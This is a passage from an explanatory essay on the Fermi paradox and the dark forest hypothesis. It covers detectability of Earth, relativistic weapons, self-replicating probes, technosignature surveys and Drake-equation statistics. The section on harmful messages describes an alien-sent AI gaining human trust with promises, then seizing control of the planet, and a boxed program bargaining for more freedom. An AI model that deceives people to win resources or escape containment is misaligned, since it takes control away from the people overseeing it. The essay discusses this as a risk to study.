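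| Mobile phone networks | 4 |
| City lights | 0.036 |

The nearest star beyond the Sun is just over 4 light years away, so anyone there with telescopes like ours could not detect our phones or city lights. The distance at which a radio signal can be detected grows only with the square root of the receiver's sensitivity. Aliens with receivers 10,000 times as sensitive could detect our phone networks from 400 light years away, but only after the signals had travelled for 400 years.

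Astronomers use planetary radar to bounce radio waves off planets and asteroids. Its narrow beam concentrates its power, which gives it a long range but means that anyone outside the beam would probably miss it. In *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026), a radar astronomer reports transmitting for a little over 85 hours in about 20 years, or roughly 0.05 per cent of the time. The astronomer considers the chance of detecting another civilization's stray radar signals small, and the chance of aliens detecting Earth's should be small for the same reason.

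The Deep Space Network, a set of large dishes that communicate with distant spacecraft, transmits much more often. Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025), in *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, examined 20 years of its schedules and found that its beams covered about 15 per cent of the sky, mostly near the plane in which the planets orbit. Aliens who listened when Earth and Mars were lined up from their point of view would have had a 77 per cent chance of listening during a transmission, about 400,000 times the chance for a random observer at a random time.

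Fan and colleagues estimate that the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia could detect a typical transmission from about 23 light years away. Both this distance and the fairly similar 65 light years in the table are rough, because the two calculations make very different assumptions. The figures from Fan and colleagues imply a beam more than 400 times as strong as the one in the table, but spread over a band of frequencies 100,000 times as wide, which makes it harder to pick out from noise.

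Estimates of how far away airport radar could be detected differ too. The Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth* (2025) gives a preliminary figure of 200 light years, based on the combined output of airports around the world. Sheikh and colleagues rank aircraft radar between the Deep Space Network and phone networks, which would put its range below 65 light years.

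Earth may also become harder to recognise as its technology advances. According to *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)* (2026), a few powerful transmitters, such as national television stations, used to produce most of Earth's radio leakage. Millions of weaker ones now contribute, and from far away their combined output would look like faint noise.

Radio has been leaving Earth for only about a century, but the atmosphere has shown signs of life for far longer. When a planet passes in front of its star, some of the starlight shines through its atmosphere, and each gas absorbs particular colours. In *Past, Present and Future Stars that can see Earth*, Kaltenegger and Faherty (2021) identified 1,715 stars within 326 light years from which observers could have seen Earth pass in front of the Sun at some point in the past 5,000 years. Human radio waves had reached only 75 of the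 stars in their catalogue.

Observers could have recognised Earth as a living world, mainly from its oxygen, for perhaps 500 million years. Kaltenegger and Faherty say about a billion, but the shorter figure is safer. Oxygen first rose between 2.4 and 2.1 billion years ago, but *Testing Earth-like atmospheric evolution on exo-Earths through oxygen absorption* (2020) puts its level after that rise at between a ten-thousandth and a tenth of today's. It reached modern levels only after a second rise about 600 million years ago. *False negatives for remote life detection on ocean-bearing planets* (2017) concludes that oxygen and ozone were poor signs of life on Earth until about 500 million years ago.

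The galaxy is about 100,000 light years wide, so light that left Earth 500 million years ago has already crossed it. Anyone in the galaxy with a good enough telescope and a suitable view could therefore know that Earth has life. Evidence of radio technology has reached only the stars within about 100 light years, probably around 9,000 of the galaxy's 100 billion or more.

Radio silence could hide a civilization but not its biosphere, which matters for the dark forest argument. An attacker that destroyed every living planet it found could have struck Earth long before humans evolved, while one that waited for radio signals would have had much less time. If it launched a weapon at 0.9 times the speed of light as soon as it heard the first broadcasts, it would have to be less than about 47 light years away for the weapon to arrive within a century of those broadcasts.

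### A fast projectile

An object moving near the speed of light has an energy of motion of (γ − 1)*mc*², where *m* is its mass, *v* is its speed, *c* is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At 0.9 times the speed of light, γ is about 2.29, so a one-tonne object carries 1.29 × 1,000 × (3 × 10⁸)², or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules. This equals about 28 gigatonnes of TNT, more than 500 times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested.

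An asteroid about 700 metres across, arriving at 20 kilometres a second, would have roughly the same energy. That could devastate a large region, but it probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) puts the energy of the Chicxulub impact, which wiped out most of the dinosaurs, at around 10²³ joules. Matching it would take about 860 tonnes, roughly the mass of two fully loaded jumbo jets, travelling at 0.9 times the speed of light.

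A small projectile moving at nearly the speed of light might not do the same damage as an asteroid with equal energy. The Chicxulub asteroid dug a huge crater and threw up material that blocked sunlight around the world, whereas the projectile might break up into a spray of particles and release much of its energy in the air. Even an impact as bad as Chicxulub might leave some people alive in shelters with stored food, so an attacker that wanted to be certain of killing everyone would probably send several projectiles.

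Humanity's power capacity is on the order of 10¹³ watts, according to Reiss and Feng. Accelerating one tonne to 0.9 times the speed of light would take more than four months of that output if no energy were wasted, and about 37 years if only 1 per cent of it reached the projectile. A civilization that could use all the light of a star like the Sun would have enough energy, since the Sun emits 10²³ joules in less than a thousandth of a second.

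Getting the energy into the projectile is harder. Even a rocket that expelled its exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, much faster than any existing engine can, would need about 2.5 million tonnes of fuel to bring one tonne to 0.9 times the speed of light. A laser or another beam could push the projectile without making it carry fuel, as in the Breakthrough Starshot plan to send probes weighing a few grams to Alpha Centauri at a fifth of the speed of light. But the one-tonne projectile would need about 60 million times as much energy as a one-gram Starshot probe. Even if the beam pushed it with 1,000 times the force of Earth's gravity, the beam would have to stay on the projectile for about 17 hours, as the projectile travelled almost 80 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

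The attacker would also have to hit a small, moving target. From 10 light years away the flight would last about 11 years, and a sideways error of 2 centimetres a second at launch would make the weapon miss the planet. Earth moves by its own diameter about every seven minutes, so the attacker would need to predict the arrival time to within a few minutes.

A guided projectile could correct its course, but its sensors and engine would have to survive years of flying through gas and dust. At 0.9 times the speed of light, a dust grain weighing a millionth of a gram would hit with the energy of about 28 kilograms of TNT. Reiss and Feng find that vessels travelling even closer to the speed of light, with a Lorentz factor (γ) of 10,000, could barely steer. Accelerating at about the strength of Earth's gravity, such a vessel would move sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres in a year. Steering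 would be far easier at 0.9 times the speed of light.

Defence would be very difficult. People who saw the launch from 10 light years away would have about 13 months to prepare. If they first saw the projectile at the Sun's distance from Earth, they would have about 55 seconds.

The energy and flight time are calculated from well-tested physics. The launcher, the guidance system and a projectile tough enough to survive the journey are assumptions, although no known physical law forbids them. A projectile would also be a poor weapon against a civilization that had spread beyond one planet, and the attacker might not know about the spread because its information would be outdated, a problem Korhonen raised.

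### An invasion fleet

An invasion would take much more than a projectile attack, because the invaders have to slow down and arrive in working order. The Royal Astronomical Society says a spacecraft using current technology would take thousands of years to reach Proxima Centauri b, the nearest potentially habitable planet outside the solar system. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take just over 40 years to get there, and 1,000 years to travel 100 light years.

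Time would pass more slowly on a ship travelling close to the speed of light than it would at home. Carl Sagan calculated that a crew accelerating continuously at about the strength of Earth's gravity could reach the centre of the galaxy after 21 years of their own time. Tens of thousands of years would pass at home, so by the time the crew completed their mission, their government might have forgotten it or no longer want it.

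The energy needed would be enormous even at modest speeds. A ship of 100,000 tonnes, about the mass of a large aircraft carrier, would carry about 4.5 × 10²² joules at a tenth of the speed of light. This is more than 140 years of humanity's present output, and the ship would also have to brake. If it didn't, it would hit Earth with almost 400 times the energy of the one-tonne projectile. An attacker could therefore kill everyone without landing, and invading would make sense only if it wanted something on Earth to survive.

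Fast ships would be vulnerable too. A one-kilogram object hitting a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would release the energy of about 108 kilotonnes of TNT, roughly seven Hiroshima bombs. Reiss and Feng consider a civilization living on vessels with a γ of 10,000, which means that time on board passes 10,000 times more slowly than outside. To such a vessel, a stationary 100-kilogram object would be as destructive as the Chicxulub asteroid. They think this vulnerability gives the civilization a strong reason to hide, or to destroy others before they can put obstacles in its way. Their argument is a physical version of Liu's fear of technological explosions, because all of human history since before farming would pass in about a year on board. But only aliens that choose to live at such speeds would have this motive, and they could reduce the danger by slowing down or changing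 course unpredictably.

Earth's resources are a weak motive for invasion because they would cost too much to transport. Sending cargo home at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 126 million kilowatt-hours per kilogram. At 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost more than $12 million, many times the price of gold. The aliens would probably have plenty of metals and water in their own system, since both are common in asteroids and comets, so Lane expects them to want information instead.

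Settlers who meant to stay would not have to ship anything home, but they might still prefer asteroids to Earth, since they could take metal from them without lifting it out of a planet's gravity. Earth also holds only a small share of the solar system's material; Jupiter alone has about 318 times its mass. Settlers who wanted the Sun's energy might still kill people. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so they might surround the Sun with solar collectors to capture the rest, which could freeze Earth even if they had no interest in the planet.

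The case against interstellar piracy is based on well-established physics, but it doesn't apply to settlers or to attackers who act out of fear. Both would need ships that could keep a crew or machines working for decades or centuries, and nobody has built such a ship.

### Machines that copy themselves

A civilization that wanted to reach every star in a galaxy of 100 billion could send one self-replicating probe instead of billions of ordinary ones. The probe would slow down at a nearby star, find an asteroid and mine it for metals and fuel. It would then build a factory to make new probes, including their engines and computers, and launch them towards other stars. If every probe made two copies, 37 rounds of copying would produce more than 100 billion probes, enough for every star.

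The distance between stars would limit how fast the probes spread. Suppose each probe travels 10 light years at a tenth of the speed of light and then takes 100 years to copy itself. The probes advance 10 light years every 200 years, so they cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in 2 million years. If copying takes 1,000 years instead, the crossing takes 11 million years. Both times are very short compared with the age of the galaxy.

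In the early 1980s, the physicist Frank Tipler estimated that probes with conventional rockets could explore the galaxy in about 300 million years. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), a paper on how a civilization could spread to other galaxies, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg considered probes travelling at 50, 80 and 99 per cent of the speed of light. At those speeds, a direct flight across the Milky Way would take about 200,000, 125,000 and 101,000 years. Their plan starts with taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun. The estimates differ mostly because Tipler assumed less advanced engines, but even his 300 million years is less than a tenth of the age of the Earth.

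Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock. Von Neumann showed that self-copying machines are logically possible, and living cells show that they are physically possible. Reiss and Feng point out that some cyanobacteria can double in number within hours. But bacteria live among ready-made nutrients, while a probe would have to make computer chips and an interstellar engine out of an asteroid, without help, after centuries in space. The crossing times are easy to calculate, but the calculation assumes that such a machine exists.

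In the berserker scenario, the probes destroy any life or technology they find. One already in the solar system would avoid most of the difficulties of attacking from another star. It could wait among the asteroids until it detected radio signals, then act on information that was minutes or hours old. It might not need a fast projectile either, because a large asteroid already has enough energy to cause a mass extinction if something pushes it onto a collision course. NASA's DART spacecraft slightly changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022. Diverting one as large as the Chicxulub asteroid would take far more effort, but a berserker could spend centuries on it.

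The builders would have to trust their machines for millions of years. If probes copied themselves 100 billion times and each copy had a one-in-a-billion chance of a dangerous fault, about 100 dangerous lineages would result. The builders' descendants might also change so much that berserkers no longer recognised them. The builders could reduce the danger of faults by having each probe check its copies and destroy any that differed from the original, since engineers already know how to store information with extremely few errors. Dangerous mutation is therefore not inevitable, but careful builders might still decide that the machines weren't worth the risk.

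If probes did mutate, some might start to take the materials they need from other probes. The astrophysicist Duncan Forgan studied this in *Predator–prey behaviour in self-replicating interstellar probes* (2019), using a type of model that ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. In its simplest form, the model has two equations:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN* − *aNP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baNP* − *mP*

Here *N* is the number of prey probes and *P* the number of predators. Prey copy themselves at a rate *r*, and *a* measures how well predators catch them. Each catch produces *b* new predators, and predators break down at a rate *m*. The two populations are in balance when *N* = *m*/(*ba*) and *P* = *r*/*a*. If predators become twice as good at catching prey, both of these numbers halve, because predators that catch too many prey run out of material for new predators.

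Forgan applied models of this type to probes moving through a network of stars. He found many stable outcomes in which large numbers of prey survived, sometimes outnumbering the predators, so predators would be unlikely to clear the galaxy of probes. This is little reassurance about berserkers, however, because a berserker that builds its copies from asteroids doesn't need its victims. It could destroy every civilization in the galaxy and still have as much material as before. Probes that fed only on other probes would have little reason to visit Earth, at least until people built machines they could prey on.

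### A harmful message

A message travels at the speed of light and needs no engine to propel it or slow it down on arrival. A strong enough radio transmitter can send a complicated program between stars. At 1,000 bits a second, a gigabyte takes about three months to send. But a message can't harm a planet on its own, so the people who receive it would have to run the program it carries.

The futurist Alexey Turchin has described a scenario in which a signal attracts attention and then explains how to build a computer and run an artificial intelligence on it. The artificial intelligence might promise to cure diseases or end poverty, and once people trusted it with enough resources, it might take control and use the planet to send the same message onwards. The message would spread from one civilization to another rather like a self-replicating probe, with its victims copying it. The sender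 might instead describe a device, such as the disguised bomb that Naudé imagines.

Senders wouldn't know how the receivers' computers worked, and even human programmers struggle to write software that runs properly on an unfamiliar system. It is therefore very implausible that a signal could take over a radio telescope's computers directly. Turchin's scenario avoids this problem by having the receivers build the computer from instructions, but those instructions would have to be clear to minds that the senders had never encountered. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that strangers in space couldn't understand each other, which is a reason to doubt that the instructions would be clear, although mathematics and simple diagrams might be easier to explain than intentions.

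People could also refuse to run the program. That would be easy if one cautious laboratory had the only copy, but a protocol that SETI researchers adopted in 2010 calls for full disclosure of a confirmed signal. Once the data were public, a single government, company or enthusiast might be able to run the program, and each would have a reason to hurry if it expected others to run it.

In 2018, Michael Hippke and John Learned concluded that nobody could guarantee making an alien message safe before studying it if it was more complex than plain text or simple images, which people can print and read on paper. Researchers might run a program from the message on an isolated computer, perhaps on the Moon, with explosives ready to destroy it. But they would have to communicate with the program to learn anything, and it could offer them something such as a cure for cancer in exchange for more freedom.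 Hippke and Learned still thought people should read a message, because they judged the risk very small and the possible benefits large.

Messages would be most useful to an expansionist civilization if its ships were slow. If it spreads at 0.9 times the speed of light and broadcasts from the start, it occupies 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, of the volume its signals have reached. Only signals have reached the other 27 per cent. The share reached only by signals rises to 87.5 per cent if the civilization spreads at half the speed of light, and falls to 3 per cent at 99 per cent of the speed of light. A civilization that could expand at nearly the speed of light would therefore gain little by sending a dangerous program ahead of its ships.

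## What the silent sky shows

Civilizations that spread through the galaxy, broadcast to their neighbours or build structures on the scale of stars would produce effects that telescopes could detect. Astronomers have looked for such effects since the 1960s and have confirmed none. Most of these searches could have found only something far more conspicuous than humanity, which limits what can be concluded from the lack of detections.

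### What astronomers have looked for

Most radio searches look for signals concentrated in a very narrow range of frequencies, because no known natural source produces them. Breakthrough Listen, the most systematic of these programmes, has observed more than 1,000 nearby stars. According to *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025), these observations imply that fewer than 1 in 1,000 star systems within about 163 light years have a transmitter stronger than 10¹³ watts, roughly all the power humanity uses. A narrow beam could look equally strong with far less power, but this limit covers only beams pointed at Earth.

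The limit also assumes that the transmitter never stops. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025) explains that surveys can't exclude signals that come and go, because no telescope watches every star all the time. Even a search for deliberate beacons must cover eight dimensions, including direction, frequency and timing, according to *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026).

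A search for narrow signals could miss a civilization whose radio output came from millions of weak transmitters, so Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looked for any unexplained radio emission from stars within about 326 light years, using a sky survey that began in 2017. One or two unrelated radio sources were expected to line up with stars by chance, but the search found 51 matches. Fifty involved stars of kinds that emit radio waves naturally, and in the last, the radio source turned out not to be at the star.

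For a typical star, this search could have detected steady emission as weak as 4 × 10⁸ watts per hertz of bandwidth. Earth's combined leakage is about 400 watts per hertz, a million times weaker. A civilization that used all the energy available on its planet might leak 1,000 times as much as Earth and still be 1,000 times too faint to detect. Over the survey's whole frequency band, the limit corresponds to about 8 × 10¹⁷ watts, more than four times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The survey would therefore have missed civilizations like ours even if every one of those stars had one.

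Other all-sky searches have the same weakness. Henry (2026), in *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA*, used an array of low-frequency antennas that could have detected a military early-warning radar no farther away than the outer solar system, well short of the nearest star.

Waste heat is harder to conceal than radio, because a civilization must eventually get rid of the energy it uses. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors around a star. It would block some of the star's light and glow in the infrared. Project Hephaistos picked out a few candidates from about 5 million stars, and in 2025 the James Webb Space Telescope looked at two of them. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the extra infrared light came from a distant galaxy almost exactly behind each star. Earlier images had been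 too blurred to separate the star from the galaxy, and most of the original candidates show evidence of the same confusion.

A civilization that had spread through its galaxy might collect a noticeable share of the starlight. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, modelled the stars, dust and black holes of 129 nearby galaxies and looked for infrared light that these couldn't explain. They tested the method by adding simulated waste heat to the data. In galaxies that form few new stars, they could detect swarms of collectors that took as little as 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight. They found no swarms, and conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms taking a quarter of the starlight.

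A rule of thumb gives nearly the same figure. If none of *N* objects has some property, the 95 per cent upper limit on how common it is is about 3/*N*, and 3/129 is 2.3 per cent. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) applies this rule to a much larger sample of about 20,000 galaxies. Curtis and colleagues object that the larger study leaves out galaxies whose colours resemble those of intense star formation, which could exclude an inhabited galaxy along with the natural ones.

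The waste-heat searches are therefore fairly strong evidence against civilizations that remake whole galaxies, but none of them would detect a civilization that stayed on one planet.

### Closer to home

Any probe inside the solar system would be much easier to detect than a transmitter near another star. In July 2025 astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third known object from outside the solar system to pass through it. Later that month, Adam Hibberd, Adam Crowl and Avi Loeb wrote that it was most likely a natural comet. Largely as an exercise, they also suggested that it might be alien technology, and perhaps hostile, citing the dark forest argument. They pointed out that its orbit lay close to the plane of the planets and took it unusually near Venus, Mars and Jupiter.

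Coincidences noticed after the event are weak evidence, because almost any orbit has something unusual about it. Observations favoured the view that 3I/ATLAS was a comet. The Hubble telescope photographed a cloud of dust around it, and the Webb telescope detected carbon dioxide and water, which ice releases as the Sun warms it. According to *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025), radio telescopes could detect a transmitter about as weak as a mobile phone on an object this close, and radio searches in 2025 found no artificial signal from 3I/ATLAS. A dormant probe buried in a comet could produce the same observations, but none of them suggests that there was one.

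Official investigations of unidentified aerial phenomena, the current term for UFOs, haven't found alien technology. An independent team appointed by NASA reported in September 2023 that it had found no reason to conclude that any sighting had an extraterrestrial source. In March 2024, the US Defense Department's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office reached a similar conclusion after reviewing government investigations since 1945. Its annual report in November 2024 covered 757 new reports. The office traced the cases it could resolve to ordinary objects such as balloons, birds and drones. Many others remained unexplained because it lacked enough data to analyse them, and it identified 21 that deserved further study.

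### How surprising is the silence?

Silence is puzzling only to people who expected company. That expectation usually comes from the Drake equation:

*N* = *R* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀ × *L*

Here *N* is the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy and *R* is the number of stars that form each year. The next factors are the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each such star, and the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology. *L* is the number of years a civilization stays detectable.

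People usually estimate the number of civilizations by putting in a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this creates the paradox. In their invented example, the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty more than 21 per cent of the time. This is because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny, a possibility that single guesses leave out.

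Sandberg and colleagues then used ranges based on their reading of the science. The range for *L*, for example, runs from 100 years to 10 billion years. The origin of life has by far the widest range, because nobody knows how often chemistry produces a living cell. They let the rate vary by many tens of orders of magnitude, so life might begin on nearly every suitable planet or on practically none.

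The average *N* was 27 million, but the median was only 0.32, because a minority of very crowded galaxies pulled up the average. In 52 per cent of cases *N* was below 1, which Sandberg and colleagues treat as meaning that humanity is alone in the galaxy. In 38 per cent it was so low that humanity would probably be alone in the observable universe. When they mixed other researchers' published guesses instead of using their own ranges, these figures fell to 30 and 10 per cent.

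They then asked how several kinds of negative observation would change the estimate.

| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None taken into account | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in a large infrared survey | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

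Hearing nothing from nearby stars barely changes the estimate because the samples are so small. If a million of the galaxy's 300 billion stars had detectable civilizations, a perfect search of 1,000 stars would still find nothing 99.7 per cent of the time. The absence of settlers changes it much more, since a single civilization could in principle reach every star. But the 99.6 per cent figure depends on the assumption that civilizations spread and stay, and the smaller changes deserve more weight if that assumption is doubtful.

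The result depends mainly on the range of values used for the origin of life. Even if every other factor takes its most optimistic published value, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is still 41 per cent. Evidence that life began independently on Mars, for instance, would rule out most of the very low values and make an empty galaxy less plausible. The calculation also assumes that at least 1 per cent of civilizations are detectable, so it doesn't cover a galaxy in which nearly every civilization hides.

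### Civilizations that would fill the sky

Hanson thinks other civilizations probably exist but are too far away to have reached us. His model starts from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared very early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times as long, so most of the time in which life could evolve lies in the future.

The puzzle is greater if life has to pass through several hard steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet's lifetime. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *T* is proportional to *Tⁿ*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Hanson, Martin and colleagues calculate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there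 are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that expansionist civilizations will eventually occupy nearly all of space and prevent new ones from arising there, so any civilization that evolves independently has to do so before they arrive. On this account, humanity is early compared with all the civilizations that could have evolved in an empty universe, but not compared with those that will evolve before space is occupied.

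The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from what we can observe:

1. **The number of hard steps.** If *e* steps occurred during Earth's 5.4 billion habitable years, each step, and the time left over at the end, should average 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests about four steps. Life appeared within about 0.4 billion years, which suggests twelve or thirteen. After some adjustments, the middle estimate for the model is six.
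2. **How often expansionist civilizations arise.** Humanity might become one within the next 10 million years or so, so Hanson and colleagues treat today's date as a typical time for one to begin.
3. **How fast they expand.** At such a date they should already hold a third to a half of the universe, and if they spread slowly, we would see enormous altered regions in the sky. If they travel at more than about half the speed of light, most of those close enough to see would already have arrived, and humans would never have evolved.

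With these values, humanity's descendants would meet an expansionist civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In one typical version, with expansion at half the speed of light, there is a 1 per cent chance of a meeting within 19 million years. The model does not predict whether the two sides would fight or agree on a border.

It also implies that we are unlikely to have quieter neighbours unless expansion is very rare. If one civilization in every *R* becomes expansionist, *R* would have to exceed 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy, and 10 million before we should expect one to be active now, even if each lasts a million years. Anyone who thinks humanity has a reasonable chance of spreading to the stars should therefore expect very few hidden hunters nearby.

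The assumption about hard steps is controversial. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues that the evolution of beings like humans may have been much more predictable than the model implies, though it doesn't claim to refute the model. Without several hard steps, the puzzle about when humanity appeared mostly disappears. The puzzle also weakens if planets of small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable, but Hanson and colleagues reply that this would require nearly all of them to be uninhabitable.

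Another objection is that if expansionists control so much of the universe, most thinking beings might belong to their civilizations, which makes it odd that we don't. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) finds this picture in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales, but adds that searches of distant galaxies could test the picture. For now, the silence can't confirm the model, because Hanson and colleagues used that silence to estimate how fast expansionists spread.

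*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) reaches a related result without hard steps. Kipping supposes that self-spreading machines, or anything else that prevents observers from existing in the places it reaches, arise at a constant rate in every galaxy. If they began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, they would have filled half the universe by now even if they had arisen only about once per million galaxies. At nearly the speed of light, once per billion galaxies would be enough. The mere existence of humans can't show that such machines are rarer than this, or that the rest of the universe is free of them, because observers can exist only in places the machines haven't reached.

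### Does silence suggest hostility?

The dark forest argument predicts the silent sky we observe. This silence supports the argument over another explanation only if that explanation makes silence less likely. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities they give it. If both make silence certain, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

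The table starts from invented probabilities for five explanations. It assumes that the first four guarantee silence, and that conspicuous neighbours would have had a 10 per cent chance of going unnoticed so far.

| Explanation | Before the searches | Chance of silence | After the searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is nobody else | 40% | 100% | 49% |
| Others are too far away | 30% | 100% | 37% |
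| Others are hiding | 5% | 100% | 6% |
| Others have been destroyed | 5% | 100% | 6% |
| Others are common and conspicuous | 20% | 10% | 2% |

Silence makes it slightly more probable that civilizations are hiding or have been destroyed, but it raises the probability of an empty or sparse galaxy by the same proportion. Someone who thought the dark forest hypothesis unlikely before looking at the sky should still think it unlikely afterwards. The row for destroyed civilizations would also include any that destroyed themselves.

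The table overstates the case for hiding, because a crowded galaxy, unlike an empty one, is silent only if every civilization in it stays hidden. If 1,000 civilizations each had a 99.9 per cent chance of staying hidden, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only 37 per cent. But existing searches would probably miss most of those that failed, which raises the chance that the galaxy would appear silent.

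In *Too Damned Quiet?*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2011) describes how a galaxy might become quiet even if few of its inhabitants chose to hide. Many successful species on Earth live in full view of their competitors, but inhabited planets may be so far apart that predators can find only those whose inhabitants reveal themselves. Conspicuous civilizations would then die out. The survivors would include cautious civilizations, ones with no interest in exploring, and ones so strange that nobody recognised them as alive.

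Suppose equal numbers of civilizations start out loud and quiet, and the quiet ones last a million years while predators destroy the loud ones after 1,000. At any moment, only about one civilization in 1,000 would be loud. But loud civilizations would be similarly rare if they blew themselves up after 1,000 years or just switched off their transmitters. So even if we proved that loud civilizations were rare, we wouldn't know from that alone why.

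Like Yu, Kent recognises that an attacker might expose itself, since a planet that suddenly falls silent could show other predators where to look. This is a problem for his own idea, because if fear of exposure deters every predator, loud civilizations go on broadcasting and the selection stops. He therefore claims only that selection might make conspicuous civilizations much rarer, and admits that even this may not be the most likely outcome. He also notes that cautious civilizations have a reason to attack a noisy neighbour, since it might draw predators to the whole area.

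Some observations could favour the dark forest over rival explanations, though astronomers would first have to find other civilizations to watch. As Kent points out, if several civilizations in one region fell silent in quick succession, self-destruction would become a less convincing explanation.

### Earth's survival as evidence

Life has existed on Earth for nearly 4 billion years, but this does not show that aliens who sterilize planets are rare. As Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) explain in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, even if catastrophes sterilized a typical region every 10,000 years, anyone alive to study their planet's history would find that it had escaped.

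To avoid this bias, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes strike a region at random, once every *τ* years on average, the chance that it is still untouched after time *t* is e^(−*t*/*τ*). If *τ* were 1 billion years, only about one region in 9,000 would still have been untouched when Earth formed, and most observers would live on much older planets. By comparing Earth's date with estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that *τ* is more than 1.1 billion years. That would put the risk below one in 10 million per century. Their list of catastrophes included "annihilation by a hostile space-colonizing robot race".

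Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that they had counted catastrophes that happened before the planet existed. Robots that passed through this region 2 billion years before Earth formed would not have harmed it. If only later catastrophes matter, a planet's chance of surviving its first 4.6 billion years is e^(−4.6/*τ*), where *τ* is the average time between catastrophes in billions of years. That chance is the same whether the planet formed early or late, so Earth's late formation provides no information about *τ*.

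Kent's reply is convincing for attackers who strike and move on. It is weaker against an expansionist civilization that permanently occupies a region and stops new life from arising there, because an early arrival would then leave no later observers. But Tegmark and Bostrom assume a constant risk, while in Hanson's model the risk grows steeply as more civilizations appear, so their figure doesn't apply directly to his expansionists.

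Even if the bound is right, it covers only catastrophes unrelated to human activity. Aliens who attack planets that emit radio signals would have had no reason to attack Earth until about a century ago, so nearly all of its history provides no evidence about them. Earth's long survival is better evidence about berserkers that attack any living planet, since its oxygen has been detectable for hundreds of millions of years, but survivorship bias weakens that evidence too.

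### Could AI explain the silence?

The obstacle that Hanson calls the Great Filter might lie in humanity's past, for example at the origin of life, or in its future. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes Bostrom as saying that a technology could be a future filter if virtually all advanced civilizations discover it and almost none survive the discovery.

That paper's own candidate is biotechnology. Suppose a million people could each make a pathogen that would end civilization, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of releasing it. The risk would be about 0.1 per cent a year, and half of all such civilizations would be gone within about 700 years. A pathogen would also leave no successor to send signals or probes.

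In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes AI instead, because he expects it to advance much faster than space travel. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, the number of technical civilizations in the galaxy is about 0.01 times their average lifetime in years, so if they last 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at a time.

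The sky could be silent even if civilizations lasted longer. If they lasted a million years, the same values would give 10,000 of them, but existing surveys would probably miss them all if they leaked no more radio than Earth does. If life rarely begins, the galaxy would be almost empty however long civilizations lasted. When Sandberg and colleagues take the absence of settlers into account, their median estimate of how often life begins falls by a factor of about 10³⁷, but their median estimate of how long civilizations last stays the same. The silence is therefore much better evidence for a filter behind us than for one ahead.

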